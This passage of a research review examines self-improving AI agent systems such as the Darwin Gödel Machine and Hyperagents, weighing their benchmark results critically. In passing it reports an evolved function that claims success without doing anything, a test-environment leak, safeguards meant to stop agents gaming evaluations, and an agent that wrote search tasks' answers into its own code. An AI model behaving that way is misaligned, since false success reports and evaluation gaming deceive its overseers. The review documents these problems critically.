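A has the higher score, and the Darwin Gödel Machine would give it about twice B's chance of being the next parent. But both of A's children are worse than A, and both of B's are better than B, so B looks like the better agent to develop again. The estimate ranks them that way. (Both methods would be most likely to develop B's second child next. They disagree about which older agent to return to.)

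The estimate is an average over the clade, although the definition concerns the clade's best agent. If B had five more children that each failed 20 tasks out of 20, its clade would fall to 36 of 160, or 22.5%, well below A's, despite still containing the best agent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reduces this problem by testing weak agents less. If it had stopped testing each of the five after two failures, B's clade would stand at 36 of 70, or 51%, still above A's.

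### Dividing effort between creating and testing

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new agent on a whole batch of tasks before it creates another. The Huxley-Gödel Machine decides after every single test what to do next:

1. If the number of agents is no greater than N^0.6, where N is the number of tests so far, it creates an agent. Otherwise it runs another test.
2. To choose a parent, it draws a random number for each agent from the distribution Beta(τ(1 + passes), τ(1 + failures)), using the clade's totals, and develops the agent with the highest number.
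3. To choose an agent to test, it does the same with each agent's own totals, and gives the winner one new task.

This way of choosing is called Thompson sampling. An agent with few results has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes high enough for it to be chosen. If A and B were the only candidates and τ = 1, B would be chosen as parent about 95% of the time. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It grows from 1 at the start to 10 when a tenth of the budget is left, which narrows the distributions and concentrates the search on the agents with the best results so far.

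By this rule, 800 tests support about 55 agents. The same number would pay for 60 tests on each of only 13.

At the end, the search returns the agent that it can most safely believe is good, using a low percentile of each agent's distribution. An agent that passed 45 tests out of 60 would beat one that passed 9 out of 10, because its 1st percentile is about 60% rather than 53%. (The printed formula uses the cumulative distribution where it needs the inverse, and with the stated setting every agent would tie. The 1st percentile seems to be what they meant.)

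### What the theorem does and doesn't prove

Wang and colleagues prove that anyone who knew the exact clade metaproductivity of every agent could implement a Gödel machine, under assumptions that simplify Schmidhuber's original setting:

- Only the final agent's success rate matters, and there are no rewards before the end.
- An agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it takes the test or on what happened earlier.
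- The machine has full knowledge of the utility function, and its proofs use up none of the budget.
- The budget is finite and known, and each self-modification costs exactly one unit.

The paper's version of the machine considers only two agents at a time, a parent and its newest child. It either accepts the child as the next parent or keeps the current one, and the final agent must come from the last pair. So once the machine chooses an agent, every agent it can still reach is in that agent's clade. An agent's clade metaproductivity therefore equals the expected final result of choosing it, and always choosing the agent with the higher value is optimal.

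This is close to a restatement of the problem, since anyone who knew exactly how well each choice would turn out could choose well. The theorem puts no bound on the error of the estimate, which averages past results even though the quantity being estimated is defined by the best future one. It also ignores the resources that testing uses and covers a machine that can't go back to older agents, whereas the actual search spends resources on testing and does go back to older agents. The paper describes its method as an approximation of the optimal self-improving machine, which explains where the idea came from but doesn't show that the method is nearly optimal.

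### Results on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot

Wang and colleagues gave all three methods the same starting agent and a budget of 800 tests. The Polyglot runs used two Qwen3-Coder models, a large one to modify the agents and a small one to attempt the tasks.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| Robeyns and colleagues' agent | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
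| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine leads the Darwin Gödel Machine by two tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench and apparently by two on Polyglot, where all four scores are consistent with a set of 59 tasks. Each method has only one reported result, so leads this small could easily be luck. The Darwin Gödel Machine's run was also shorter here than in its original SWE-bench search, which used at least 2,460 tests.

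The savings in time are much larger, a factor of 2.4 on SWE-bench and 6.9 on Polyglot. Time is measured in CPU-hours, which include all the processor time reserved for a run, even time spent waiting. The Huxley-Gödel Machine starts a new job as soon as a processor is free, and every method had the same limit of 800 tests, so much of the saving probably comes from better scheduling. It also differs from the Darwin Gödel Machine in how it chooses parents, allocates tests and picks the final agent. Wang and colleagues report no run that changes only the choice of parents, so the separate effect of judging agents by their descendants remains unmeasured.

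A longer search started with an agent that had only a command shell and ran 8,000 tests drawn from all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With GPT-5 mini, the final agent solved 61.4% of the tasks, up from 53.2% for the initial agent, but the search had used these same tasks to select it.

Some of the code in the discovered agents is useless. Wang and colleagues highlight an agent that, in their reading, makes several self-modifications in one step without being told to. But the new repair function they print doesn't repair anything. For example, if a Python module is missing, the function records that it "would attempt to install" the module and reports success without installing it. The surrounding loop only logs the message, so the function does no harm. It survives because benchmark scores apply to whole agents, so an agent can inherit useless code along with useful code.

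### The claim of human-level design

SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks, 93 of which also appear in SWE-bench Verified. Wang and colleagues tested the agent from the longer search on all 300 and on the 207 that the search had never used. They compared the agent with SWE-agent, a scaffold built by people.

| Scaffold | Base model | 207 unseen tasks | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | GPT-5 mini | 34.8% | 44.0% |
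| Huxley-Gödel Machine | GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 49.0% |
| SWE-agent | GPT-5 mini | 39.6% | 47.6% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | GPT-5 | 48.8% | 57.3% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.3% | 56.7% |

The claim of human-level performance rests on the last two rows, where the generated scaffold leads by two tasks out of 300 and by one task out of the 207 unseen ones. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet was the best officially checked entry on the Lite leaderboard on 22 September 2025. But Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, found on 18 September that the newest entry there dated from 27 June, while people were still submitting steadily to the Verified leaderboard. GPT-5 came out in August, so no human-built entry on the Lite leaderboard had used it.

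The restriction to checked entries matters too. SWE-bench marks the entries that its own team ran or directly checked. Martinez and Franch list higher scores on Lite, 60.3% from an open-source academic collaboration and 60.0% from a small company. Those entries solved nine and eight more tasks than the Huxley-Gödel Machine, but presumably neither had the mark. It is reasonable to prefer checked results because submitters don't have to disclose how they got their scores, as Martinez and Franch point out in an earlier version of the study, *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025). But Wang and colleagues don't report that the SWE-bench team checked their 57.3% either.

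So the headline result compares a new scaffold on a newer model with an older entry on a leaderboard that few people were still using. The comparison on GPT-5 mini is fairer because both scaffolds use the same model, and their results are about equal. That is respectable for a search that began with a bare shell, although the bare shell was already only 10 unseen tasks behind SWE-agent. The search raised the number of tasks solved by 11, and replacing GPT-5 mini with GPT-5 in the finished scaffold added another 18.

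Wang and colleagues also tested the agent on SWE-bench-Live, which has more recent tasks. With GPT-5.1 Codex mini it solved 27.0%, against 24.7% for the previous leader. This makes memorised answers a less likely explanation for its performance, but again doesn't show how much of that performance comes from the scaffold rather than the model.

### Group-Evolving Agents

The Huxley-Gödel Machine pools the scores of related agents, but an agent still can't learn from a discovery in another branch of the tree. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) address this by selecting two parents at a time and giving each the combined experience of both.

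Weng and colleagues rank agents by α · √novelty, where α is the agent's success rate and novelty is its average distance from the four agents whose patterns of solved and failed tasks are most similar to its own. An agent with a 40% success rate and a novelty of 0.36 scores 0.24, while one with a 50% success rate and a novelty of 0.16 scores 0.20. This ranking still treats success on tasks as a sign that an agent will have good descendants, an assumption that Wang and colleagues reject.

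Each parent contributes its past code changes and the full record of one failed task. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 proposes the changes and each parent implements its own, but here o1 reads the material pooled from the parents. Two parents produce two children. The SWE-bench search made 60 agents in 30 rounds and cost about $13,000. Weng and colleagues gave the Darwin Gödel Machine the same number of agents and the same models.

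| Benchmark | Group-Evolving Agents | Darwin Gödel Machine | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.0% | 56.7% | 71.8% (OpenHands, GPT-5) |
| Polyglot | 88.3% | 68.3% | 52.0% (Aider, GPT-5) |

Scores in the same row don't all seem to come from the same tasks. On SWE-bench, 71.0% is 355 of 500 tasks, but no whole number out of 500 gives 56.7%, which fits 34 of 60. Comparing the runners-up is fairer because their scores all fit 60 tasks. The fifth-best group-evolved agent scored 58.3%, eight tasks more than the fifth-best from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which scored 45.0%. Sharing experience therefore seems to have helped, although there was only one search of each kind.

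The 36-point lead over Aider on Polyglot is much less informative, because the base models differ and the task sets seem to differ too. The 88.3% is consistent with solving 53 of 60 tasks, which apparently include the ten used during the search, while Aider's score is consistent with a run on all 225.

The rise on SWE-bench from 20.0% to 71.0% also includes a change of model, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last ten rounds of the search. The switch can't explain the whole gain, because the final scaffold beat the initial one with every model that Weng and colleagues tried. But Princeton's leaderboard for *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a 50-task sample, lists the human-built SWE-agent at 72% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The group-evolved scaffold, to which the search added 9,663 lines of code, therefore looks about as good as a human design.

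Weng and colleagues attribute the group-evolved agents' advantage over the Darwin Gödel Machine to combining discoveries. The best group-evolved agent had eight of the nine important tools that appeared during the searches, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had five. In another test, they put bugs into an agent's code and counted the rounds needed to repair them. Groups took 1.4 rounds on average, and single agents took 5. This test favours sharing because the other member of the group was a working agent without the bug.

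*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rules for choosing which agent to develop or test, but favours test tasks that some agent has already failed. Liu and colleagues mainly object that each edit in the earlier systems relies on the record of a single failed task. Their system can also show an agent its own attempts at two different tasks, or another branch's attempt at a task the agent failed. These records already exist, so the comparisons require no extra tests. Liu and colleagues prove that such comparisons make a correct repair more likely in a model where they reliably narrow down the possible faults. Whether comparing real logs does this has to be tested. On Polyglot, their search raised the score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, from 50.8% to 93.3%.

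## Hyperagents: making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors improved coding agents, whose skill at their task overlaps with skill at editing code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to extend self-improvement to tasks where the two skills don't overlap, such as judging research papers. Jenny Zhang, the lead author, also led the work on the Darwin Gödel Machine. The team released the paper in March 2026 and revised it on 3 November.

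In the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 proposes each change, and its fixed prompt only suits coding. The prompt calls for a plan to improve "the agent's coding ability", and has slots for a GitHub issue, the agent's patch and the benchmark's private tests. There is no issue, patch or private test when the task is to predict whether a conference will accept a paper. Selecting agents by how well they judge papers also no longer selects for skill at modifying their own code.

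### One program with two parts

A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent and a meta agent. The meta agent can edit any part of the program, including its own code.

Both parts start out very simple. The task agent sends the task to the base model once and returns the reply. The meta agent has a command shell, a file editor and this instruction:

```
Modify any part of the codebase at '{repo_path}'.
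```

The editor is a good one, though, with the exact-text replacement that the Darwin Gödel Machine had to add during its search.

One iteration has four steps:

1. The outer loop draws a parent from the archive.
2. The parent's meta agent edits a copy of the whole program. It has access to the archive and to earlier test results.
3. The outer loop scores the new task agent.
4. If the new program runs, it joins the archive.

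If the loop later picks this child as a parent, the child's own meta agent makes the next edit. A meta agent that has started reading test results before it edits anything therefore passes that behavior on.

The draw in step 1 works almost as in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but the midpoint of the scoring curve is the average of the three best scores instead of a constant 0.5. If that average is 0.6, an agent that scores 0.6 has about four times the weight of one that scores 0.4, assuming neither has children. With a midpoint of 0.5, it would have less than three times the weight.

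The meta agent can change prompts, tools, memory, error handling, the parsing of replies, the control flow and the number of model calls. It can't change:

- the base model
- the evaluation function and the task data
- the number of iterations, or the time limit on each
- the rule for selecting parents

Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed for safety, to stop agents from gaming the evaluation, and to keep runs comparable.

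In a separate experiment, the agents could also rewrite the selection rule, which started as a random draw. In every run, the agents soon wrote a version of the upper confidence bound, a standard rule that gives a bonus to options the search has tried less often. With the agents' rules, the average test score in two domains was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random selection and 0.532 for the handwritten rule. None of these differences was statistically significant, so there is no sign yet that agents can write a better selection rule than people.

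### Results in coding, paper review and robotics

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times. They report the median score, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval calculated by resampling the five results. With so few runs, this interval spans the worst score to the best.

The coding experiment used the same models and number of iterations (80) as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The hyperagent's score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267 (interval 0.231 to 0.280), compared with a rise from 0.142 to 0.307 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The two gains are about equal, which is a good result for a system without coding-specific instructions, although even its best run finished below the older system.

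In *MetaShare*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built their own version of the hyperagent system as a baseline and got a median of 0.28 on the same benchmark. Their meta agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much newer model than the original's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a stronger meta agent seems to have made surprisingly little difference. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes a problem with the coding results, a leak in the test environment through the Git history in the agent's container. The hyperagents team confirmed the leak, but the older models in the original runs may not have exploited it.

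The other two domains are further from ordinary programming. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether the conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function that a learning algorithm uses to train a simulated robot. Each run had 100 iterations and optimised performance in both domains together. GPT-4o reviewed the papers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reward functions and made the self-modifications.

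The table gives scores on held-out tests.

| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Customised Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
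| Existing human-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

In both domains, the worst hyperagent run beat the best runs of the fixed meta agent, the version without an archive, and the original Darwin Gödel Machine. This is strong evidence of a difference, even with only five runs.

The customised Darwin Gödel Machine is a much stronger baseline. Zhang and colleagues rewrote its fixed prompt by hand, replacing the GitHub issue and the private tests with a description of the task and a report of the results. The new prompt asks for a plan to improve either the coding agent or the task agent. This fairly modest rewrite raised the median in paper review from 0.0 to 0.590. The hyperagents scored higher still, but their lead was not statistically significant in either domain. The hyperagents may be better, but five runs are too few to establish this unless the difference is large and consistent.

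The fixed meta agent is a weaker baseline than it looks. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a replication of Meta Agent Search in this setting, but the designer in Meta Agent Search had much fuller instructions, while the fixed meta agent keeps its one-line instruction for all 100 iterations. The comparison therefore shows that an editable procedure can recover from a very poor start. The customised Darwin Gödel Machine is a better test of whether an editable procedure also beats a good fixed one, but the result of that comparison is unclear.

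### What a score of zero means

The starting agent scored 0.0 in paper review because its answers were in the wrong format. Its prompt did not require GPT-4o to reply with exactly "accept" or "reject", and no code extracted a decision from the response. Zhang and colleagues call this an interface failure and acknowledge that part of the early improvement is learning the interface.

Learning the correct output format probably accounts for most of the gain. One agent in the search accepted 99% of papers and judged 49% of them correctly, so an agent with the correct format and no judgement would score about 0.5. By this estimate, better judgement raised the score from about 0.5 to 0.71. The human-made reviewer, from an earlier automated research system called The AI Scientist-v2, scored 0.63. With 100 test papers, the standard error of a score near 0.7 is about 0.045, so the agent's lead over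 this reviewer is suggestive at best. GPT-4o may also have memorized some of the decisions, since they were public.

The format also explains much of the table. The best paper-review runs of the original Darwin Gödel Machine (0.510) and of the version without an archive (0.560) scored about as well as guessing in the right format would. The main difference between the weaker methods and the hyperagents may be how reliably they found the format. This could affect the robot scores too, because an agent that got none of its first ten papers right received no further tests in either domain.

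Once the format was right, the search changed the reviewing instructions. In one run, the generation 39 agent adopted a "rigorous and critical" persona. By generation 54, the meta agent had concluded that such instructions were unreliable and had written itself a note to "use structured processes, not attitude instructions". It then had the reviewer list a paper's weaknesses before applying explicit rules for rejection. Later edits replaced this with seven criteria for acceptance but still included an instruction to reject when in doubt, which is arguably an attitude instruction.

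Nearly all the edits that Zhang and colleagues show for the best reviewer change the prompt or how the reply is parsed. The reviewer still calls GPT-4o once per paper. A good prompt optimiser with access to the same results might have found something similar.

### From hyperagent to walking and jumping robot

The robot experiment involves a chain of products, each of which produces the next:

1. The meta agent writes a task agent.
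2. The task agent reads a description of what the robot should do, and writes a reward function in Python.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses the reward function to train a neural network in a physics simulator.
4. The network, called a policy, controls the joints of a simulated four-legged robot, and the simulator measures how well the robot does.

During the search, the robot had to walk forward at a set speed. On the held-out test, it had to raise its torso as high as possible, and the task agent had to write a reward function for this goal without practice.

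The obvious reward for the second goal is the height of the torso, and that is what the default function returns. In simplified form:

```
def compute_reward(env):
    return env.base_pos[:, 2]
```

This reward function trains the robot to stand as tall as it can and stay there, which scores 0.348. Jumping would take the torso higher, but the robot first has to crouch, which briefly lowers its reward. A better function also has to encourage the intermediate steps.

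Early task agents had a more basic problem, which was that their reward functions often crashed because they referred to quantities that the simulator doesn't provide, such as joint torques. The meta agent helped mainly by writing documentation. In generation 8 of one run, it added a list of the available quantities to the task agent's prompt. In generations 12 and 13, it added stricter rules, code examples and typical sizes for each part of the reward.

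All five hyperagent runs beat the customised Darwin Gödel Machine's median score of 0.348 on the height test. The hyperagents' task agents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while Zhang and colleagues report that the customised Darwin Gödel Machine's agents often got stuck on rewards that made it stand tall.

The final product can move the robot's joints, which neither the meta agent nor the task agent does. But most of the learning takes place in step 3, and people supplied both the algorithm and the simulator. The one-line default reward gets the robot to 0.348, and the hyperagents' median is only 0.024 higher. The experiment also covers just one robot and two goals.

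### Measuring skill at improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments never directly measured how good an agent was at improving agents. Zhang and colleagues introduce a measure for this, called improvement@k:

imp@k(M, A, G, T) = max score(A′, T) − score(A, T), with A′ ranging over the k new agents

Here M is the meta agent under test, A is the task agent it starts from, G is the search procedure and T is a set of tasks. M may write up to k new task agents, starting from A and then building on its own earlier ones. M stays frozen, so the measure covers how well it improves other agents, not how well it improves itself. In the experiments, k is 50, and the reported gain is the test-set gain of the agent with the best validation score.

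They used it to test whether skill at improvement carries over to a new subject, mathematics grading. An agent receives an olympiad problem, a reference solution, marking guidelines and an attempted solution, and must award 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Its score is the share of 100 unseen attempts on which its grade matches a human expert's.

From each of the five earlier runs on papers and robots, the team picked one hyperagent to transfer. They chose it by its descendants, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine does, but with a different formula:

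growth(i) = average over descendants j of (αⱼ − αᵢ) · 0.6^d

where α is an agent's score and d is the number of generations between i and j. Suppose an agent scores 0.50, its child 0.60, and its two grandchildren 0.70 and 0.55. The terms are 0.10 × 0.6, 0.20 × 0.36 and 0.05 × 0.36, and their average is 0.05. The discount favours agents whose descendants improve quickly.

The team then transferred the whole hyperagent, only one of its two parts, or neither.

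| Transferred part | imp@50 in each run | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.630 |

A meta agent that had learned on tasks involving papers and robots could produce a decent mathematics grader within 50 attempts, while the initial meta agent almost never could. Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent rather than from useful prompts carried over by the task agent. Agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine brought no such benefit, with a median of 0.0.

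It is less clear what the meta agents had learned. The initial grader also scores 0.0 because of its format, so part of the imp@50 of 0.63 again comes from making the answers usable. An agent could fix the format by reading the test results, noticing that every answer has failed, and finding out why. The initial meta agent could look at those results, but its instruction doesn't suggest doing so. The hyperagents had developed code that summarises earlier test results and adds the summary to the meta agent's prompt. In the one run where the initial meta agent reached 0.56, it presumably found the right format by chance.

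The system learned, without being told, to check the results before changing the code. This is a real skill, but a person could have supplied much of it by adding one sentence to the initial instruction. Repeating the test with an initial grader that already answers in the right format would show how much the transferred meta agents have learned beyond this.

The measure also counts attempts without accounting for how much computation each one uses. Zhang and colleagues note that evolved agents may make more or fewer model calls in each iteration, up to the time limit. If the transferred meta agents use more computation per attempt, part of their advantage comes from that.

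### The tracker and the memory

Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to general tools that the meta agents built for themselves, and give two main examples. One is a performance tracker, which saves the score of every generation to a file and calculates whether scores are rising. Its central calculation amounts to this:

```
def trend(scores, window=5):
    if len(scores) < 2 * window:
        return None
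    recent = mean(scores[-window:])
    older = mean(scores[-2*window:-window])
    return recent - older
```

Suppose five generations score 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.53 and 0.55, and the next five score 0.58, 0.60, 0.61, 0.63 and 0.52. The averages are 0.53 and 0.588, so the tracker computes a trend of +0.058. A meta agent that looked only at the last score would miss this improvement and see only the drop from 0.63 to 0.52.

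The other tool is a memory file, in which the meta agent writes notes for later generations. In one run, the notes on paper review record that generation 55 had 63% accuracy but accepted only 25% of papers, and that generation 64 had 61% accuracy and a better balance between accepting and rejecting. The meta agent planned to combine their strengths, but generation 66 dropped to 52% accuracy and accepted 94% of papers. The meta agent attributed the drop to an over-correction in the previous generation, wrote explicit grounds for rejection into the prompt, and set a target accuracy of 62% to 64%.

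These notes resemble a sensible engineer's, and the diagnosis of generation 66 is surely right, because an acceptance rate of 94% can't be an accident. Other conclusions have weaker support. The notes list generation 55 as the most accurate and include a plan based on it, but with 100 papers, the two-point difference between generations 55 and 64 is well within chance, so the memory can preserve lucky results along with real ones.

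The team also found code that switches the meta agent from ambitious redesigns to small, safe fixes as the budget runs out. They didn't test a transferred meta agent without its tracker or its memory. The transfer experiment shows that the skill is in the meta agent, but which of these tools matters is a judgement from reading the code.

### Whether the improvements compound

If skill at improvement accumulates, a hyperagent that brings that skill to a new subject should end up ahead of one that starts without it. To test this, Zhang and colleagues ran the full system on mathematics grading for 200 iterations and let the meta agents continue to modify themselves. Runs that started from transferred hyperagents reached a median test score of 0.640 (0.550–0.720), compared with 0.610 (0.510–0.680) for runs that started from the initial agent. The difference was not statistically significant.

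The transferred hyperagents had also reached 0.630 after only 50 iterations with a frozen meta agent. Another 150 iterations with self-modification on added about one point. The earlier learning seems to have given them a head start that the other runs mostly made up. Zhang and colleagues fairly point out that gains become harder as scores rise, but this means the experiment can't show compounding even if it exists.

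They also started from a strong grader, which avoids the format problem, by combining a transferred meta agent with ProofAutoGrader, a human-written grader that scored 0.670 on the test set. After 200 iterations, the best new grader scored 0.700, a difference of three solutions out of 100. Accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601. That benchmark is a better test because it is larger, although it includes the solutions that the search used for training and validation.

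The new grader is better at the two middle grades. It correctly identified 43 "almost correct" solutions, compared with 13 for the old one, and 72 with partial progress, compared with 47. But it recognised fewer fully correct solutions. The average size of its errors hardly changed, from 0.178 to 0.175, probably because most of these corrections move a grade by one point out of seven. Its prompt also includes the share of solutions that should receive each grade, such as about 6% for "almost correct". This helps on this benchmark but could mislead the grader elsewhere.

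This is perhaps the most convincing improvement in the paper, because people had already put effort into the starting point, but it is small. The paper reports no run that combines ProofAutoGrader with the initial meta agent, so we can't tell how much the transferred skill contributed.

In an outside test, *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran hyperagents on six games and tested the final agents on new instances. Scores rose in five of the six games, including a combat game where the score went from 0.597 to 1.433. Transfer between games was inconsistent. The agent developed on the combat game raised the score on a farming game from 1.048 to 1.191, slightly more than an agent developed on the farming game itself, but the farming agent didn't change the score on the combat game. Xu and colleagues ran the finished agents directly on the second game, so they measured whether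 skill at playing transfers, not skill at improving.

When the first version came out, The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* suggested the approach could open the door to self-accelerating AI. Zhang and colleagues write that it could potentially support such progress, but don't claim to have shown that it does. In their experiments, improvement levelled off within a few hundred iterations. They suspect the fixed tasks and evaluation are responsible, and propose letting both change along with the agents.

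## Frontier models rewriting their own scaffolds in 2026

By 2026, coding agents were good enough that researchers could give them complete records of many earlier runs and let them work out what had gone wrong. In earlier systems, the models designing agents received much less information. In Meta Agent Search, GPT-4 received only each design's code and score, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine, o1 received the log of a single failed task. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) describe a search built on full records in *Meta-Harness*, and think it became practical only around early 2026.

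The system keeps a folder for every scaffold tried so far, with its code, its scores and a record of each prompt, tool call and reply. The meta agent is Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6. It looks through the folders with shell commands and writes a new scaffold for a frozen model. In one search, it read a median of 82 files per iteration. About 40% of the files were code from earlier scaffolds, and another 40% were records of their runs.

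Full run records seem to help a great deal. On the text classification examples used in the search, scaffolds written from code and scores alone had a median accuracy of 34.6%. Adding summaries of the runs raised this only to 34.9%, while access to the full records raised it to 50.0%. On held-out examples, the scaffold that Lee and colleagues selected scored 48.6%, against 40.9% for the best hand-designed one. On nine datasets that the search had never used, it led by 73.1% to 70.2%. El and colleagues had found that an archive of code and scores did not visibly help GPT-4, perhaps because the archive did not show how each design had failed.

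In another search, on command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2, the meta agent used the records to work out why its early rewrites had lowered the score. It started from Terminus-KIRA, a strong human-built scaffold, which scored 64.4% in this search. The first two rewrites scored 58.9% and 57.8%. Both fixed apparent bugs but also added an instruction to clean up files, which the meta agent concluded was making the agent delete things it still needed. A third rewrite without the instruction scored 63.3%. Three more changes to the prompt or the control loop also lowered the score. The seventh rewrite left the existing code alone and added one shell command, which lists the available files, languages and package managers before the first model call. This version had the best score so far.

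The evidence behind this diagnosis was thin, though the debugging looks competent. Each of the four scores is consistent with 90 attempts, so the drop that the meta agent explained amounts to five or six attempts, which could be chance. On the full benchmark of 89 tasks, the final scaffold scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA. Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score, so the whole lead could come from selecting a scaffold that happened to do well on those tasks.

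### An agent that edits the code it runs on

The meta agent's own scaffold never changes in Meta-Harness. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), the same frozen model attempts a batch of tasks and then edits the scaffold it is running on.

The editable state consists of the scaffold's source code and a file of notes that each version passes to the next. The scaffold runs on an interface that no version can edit. This interface provides a function for sending messages to the model and another for running a shell command, and it records everything that happens.

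The starting scaffold is a 49-line Python file with a short prompt, a shell tool and a loop much like the date-parser agent's. It lacks even that agent's cap on the length of command output, and it has no time limit on commands. An iteration has three steps:

1. The agent attempts 60 new tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks. These cover command-line engineering, a simulated phone, questions about US Treasury documents, customer service at a bank, and software repair.
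2. In a fresh session, the same agent receives the full records of those runs, including the graders' output. It edits the code and updates the notes. The prompt asks for improvements that will help on unseen tasks, but does not suggest which records to read or what to change.
3. The outer loop checks that the new version runs, that only the scaffold has changed, and that the number of added lines is within a budget. The budget falls from 500 lines in the first iteration to 100 in the fifth.

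The new version then replaces the old one, whether or not it scores higher. There is no archive of earlier versions and no search for a better one to build on.

Xu ran this process on four models. In the first of three runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the last two iterations used tasks from a new benchmark, Claw-Eval, a third of which require looking at images or video.

| Version | Lines of Python | Main changes |
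|---|---|---|
| Start | 49 | |
| 1 | 279 | Limits on output length and command time; shortening of long histories; direct access to each task's own tools; image viewing |
| 2 | 343 | Check before finishing; cap on image size |
| 3 | 394 | Independent review in a fresh conversation |
| 4 | 414 | Detection of the end of a conversation by matching words |
| 5 | 430 | Rules for some kinds of task; review starts with unchecked requirements |
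| 6 | 486 | Limit on how many images the agent may view |
| 7 | 524 | Deadlines for visual tasks; automatic ending after certain tool calls |

The independent review is the most inventive of these changes. The agent reasoned in its notes that a model tends to repeat its initial reasoning when it rechecks its work with the whole conversation still in context. The third version therefore clears the conversation and has the model review the result using only the task and the files.

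On one Treasury question, the agent added two differences between figures for December 2000 and got 5,283 + 37,304 = 42,587 million euros. The reviewer rechecked the source and found that a 2002 issue had revised the first pair of figures. The corrected sum, 6,870 + 37,304 = 44,174, matched the expected answer.

But the review can't explain much of the overall gain. The second run never developed a review, and the third developed one and then replaced it with an ordinary check. After five iterations, the three runs scored 60.7%, 61.0% and 60.2% on held-out tasks. All three had the output limits, time limits and shortening of long histories from the first iteration.

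### Scores on held-out tasks

The next table gives average held-out scores across the five benchmarks. The company-built scaffold is OpenAI's Codex for the GPT models and Claude Code for the GLM models.

| Model | Starting scaffold | After five iterations | Company-built scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 60.6% | 59.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | 54.3% |
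| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | 54.8% |

GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol each gained about five points, more than task sampling would explain. GLM-5.3 matched Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol matched Codex, both of which professional engineers maintain. The Codex result is more impressive because OpenAI builds Codex for its own models, whereas Claude Code was not designed for GLM. However, Codex is open source, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have learned the usual design of such scaffolds from its code or from similar projects.

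Nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from runs that had crashed or run out of time with the starting scaffold. Wrong answers became slightly more common because some of those runs now finished but gave a wrong answer. By contrast, more than half of GLM-5.3's gain came from runs that had previously ended in a wrong answer, although the range of uncertainty for that part extends almost to zero.

The same pattern appears on five benchmarks that the search had not used. GPT-5.6 Sol's average rose from 58.5% to 70.9%, close to its 71.2% with Codex. Most of the rise came from BrowseComp-Plus, where a careless document search can print millions of characters. With the starting scaffold, this made the model's next input too long and ended the run on 65 of 100 tasks. With the evolved scaffold, which cuts off long output, the model answered 57 of those 65 correctly. On the other four benchmarks, the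 average rose by only 1.6 points, within the margin of error.

The main runs use each search task only once, so they have no before-and-after scores on the same tasks, but Xu's earlier trial runs do. On the simulated phone, a search that edited the scaffold after every 12 runs raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the search tasks from 31.7% to 55.0%, but its held-out score only from 44.0% to 47.0%. The agent had written the text and answers of search tasks into its code. Editing after every 24 runs gave a lower search score, 48.3%, and a higher held-out score, 54.0%. Larger batches seem to make it harder to fix one task at a time.

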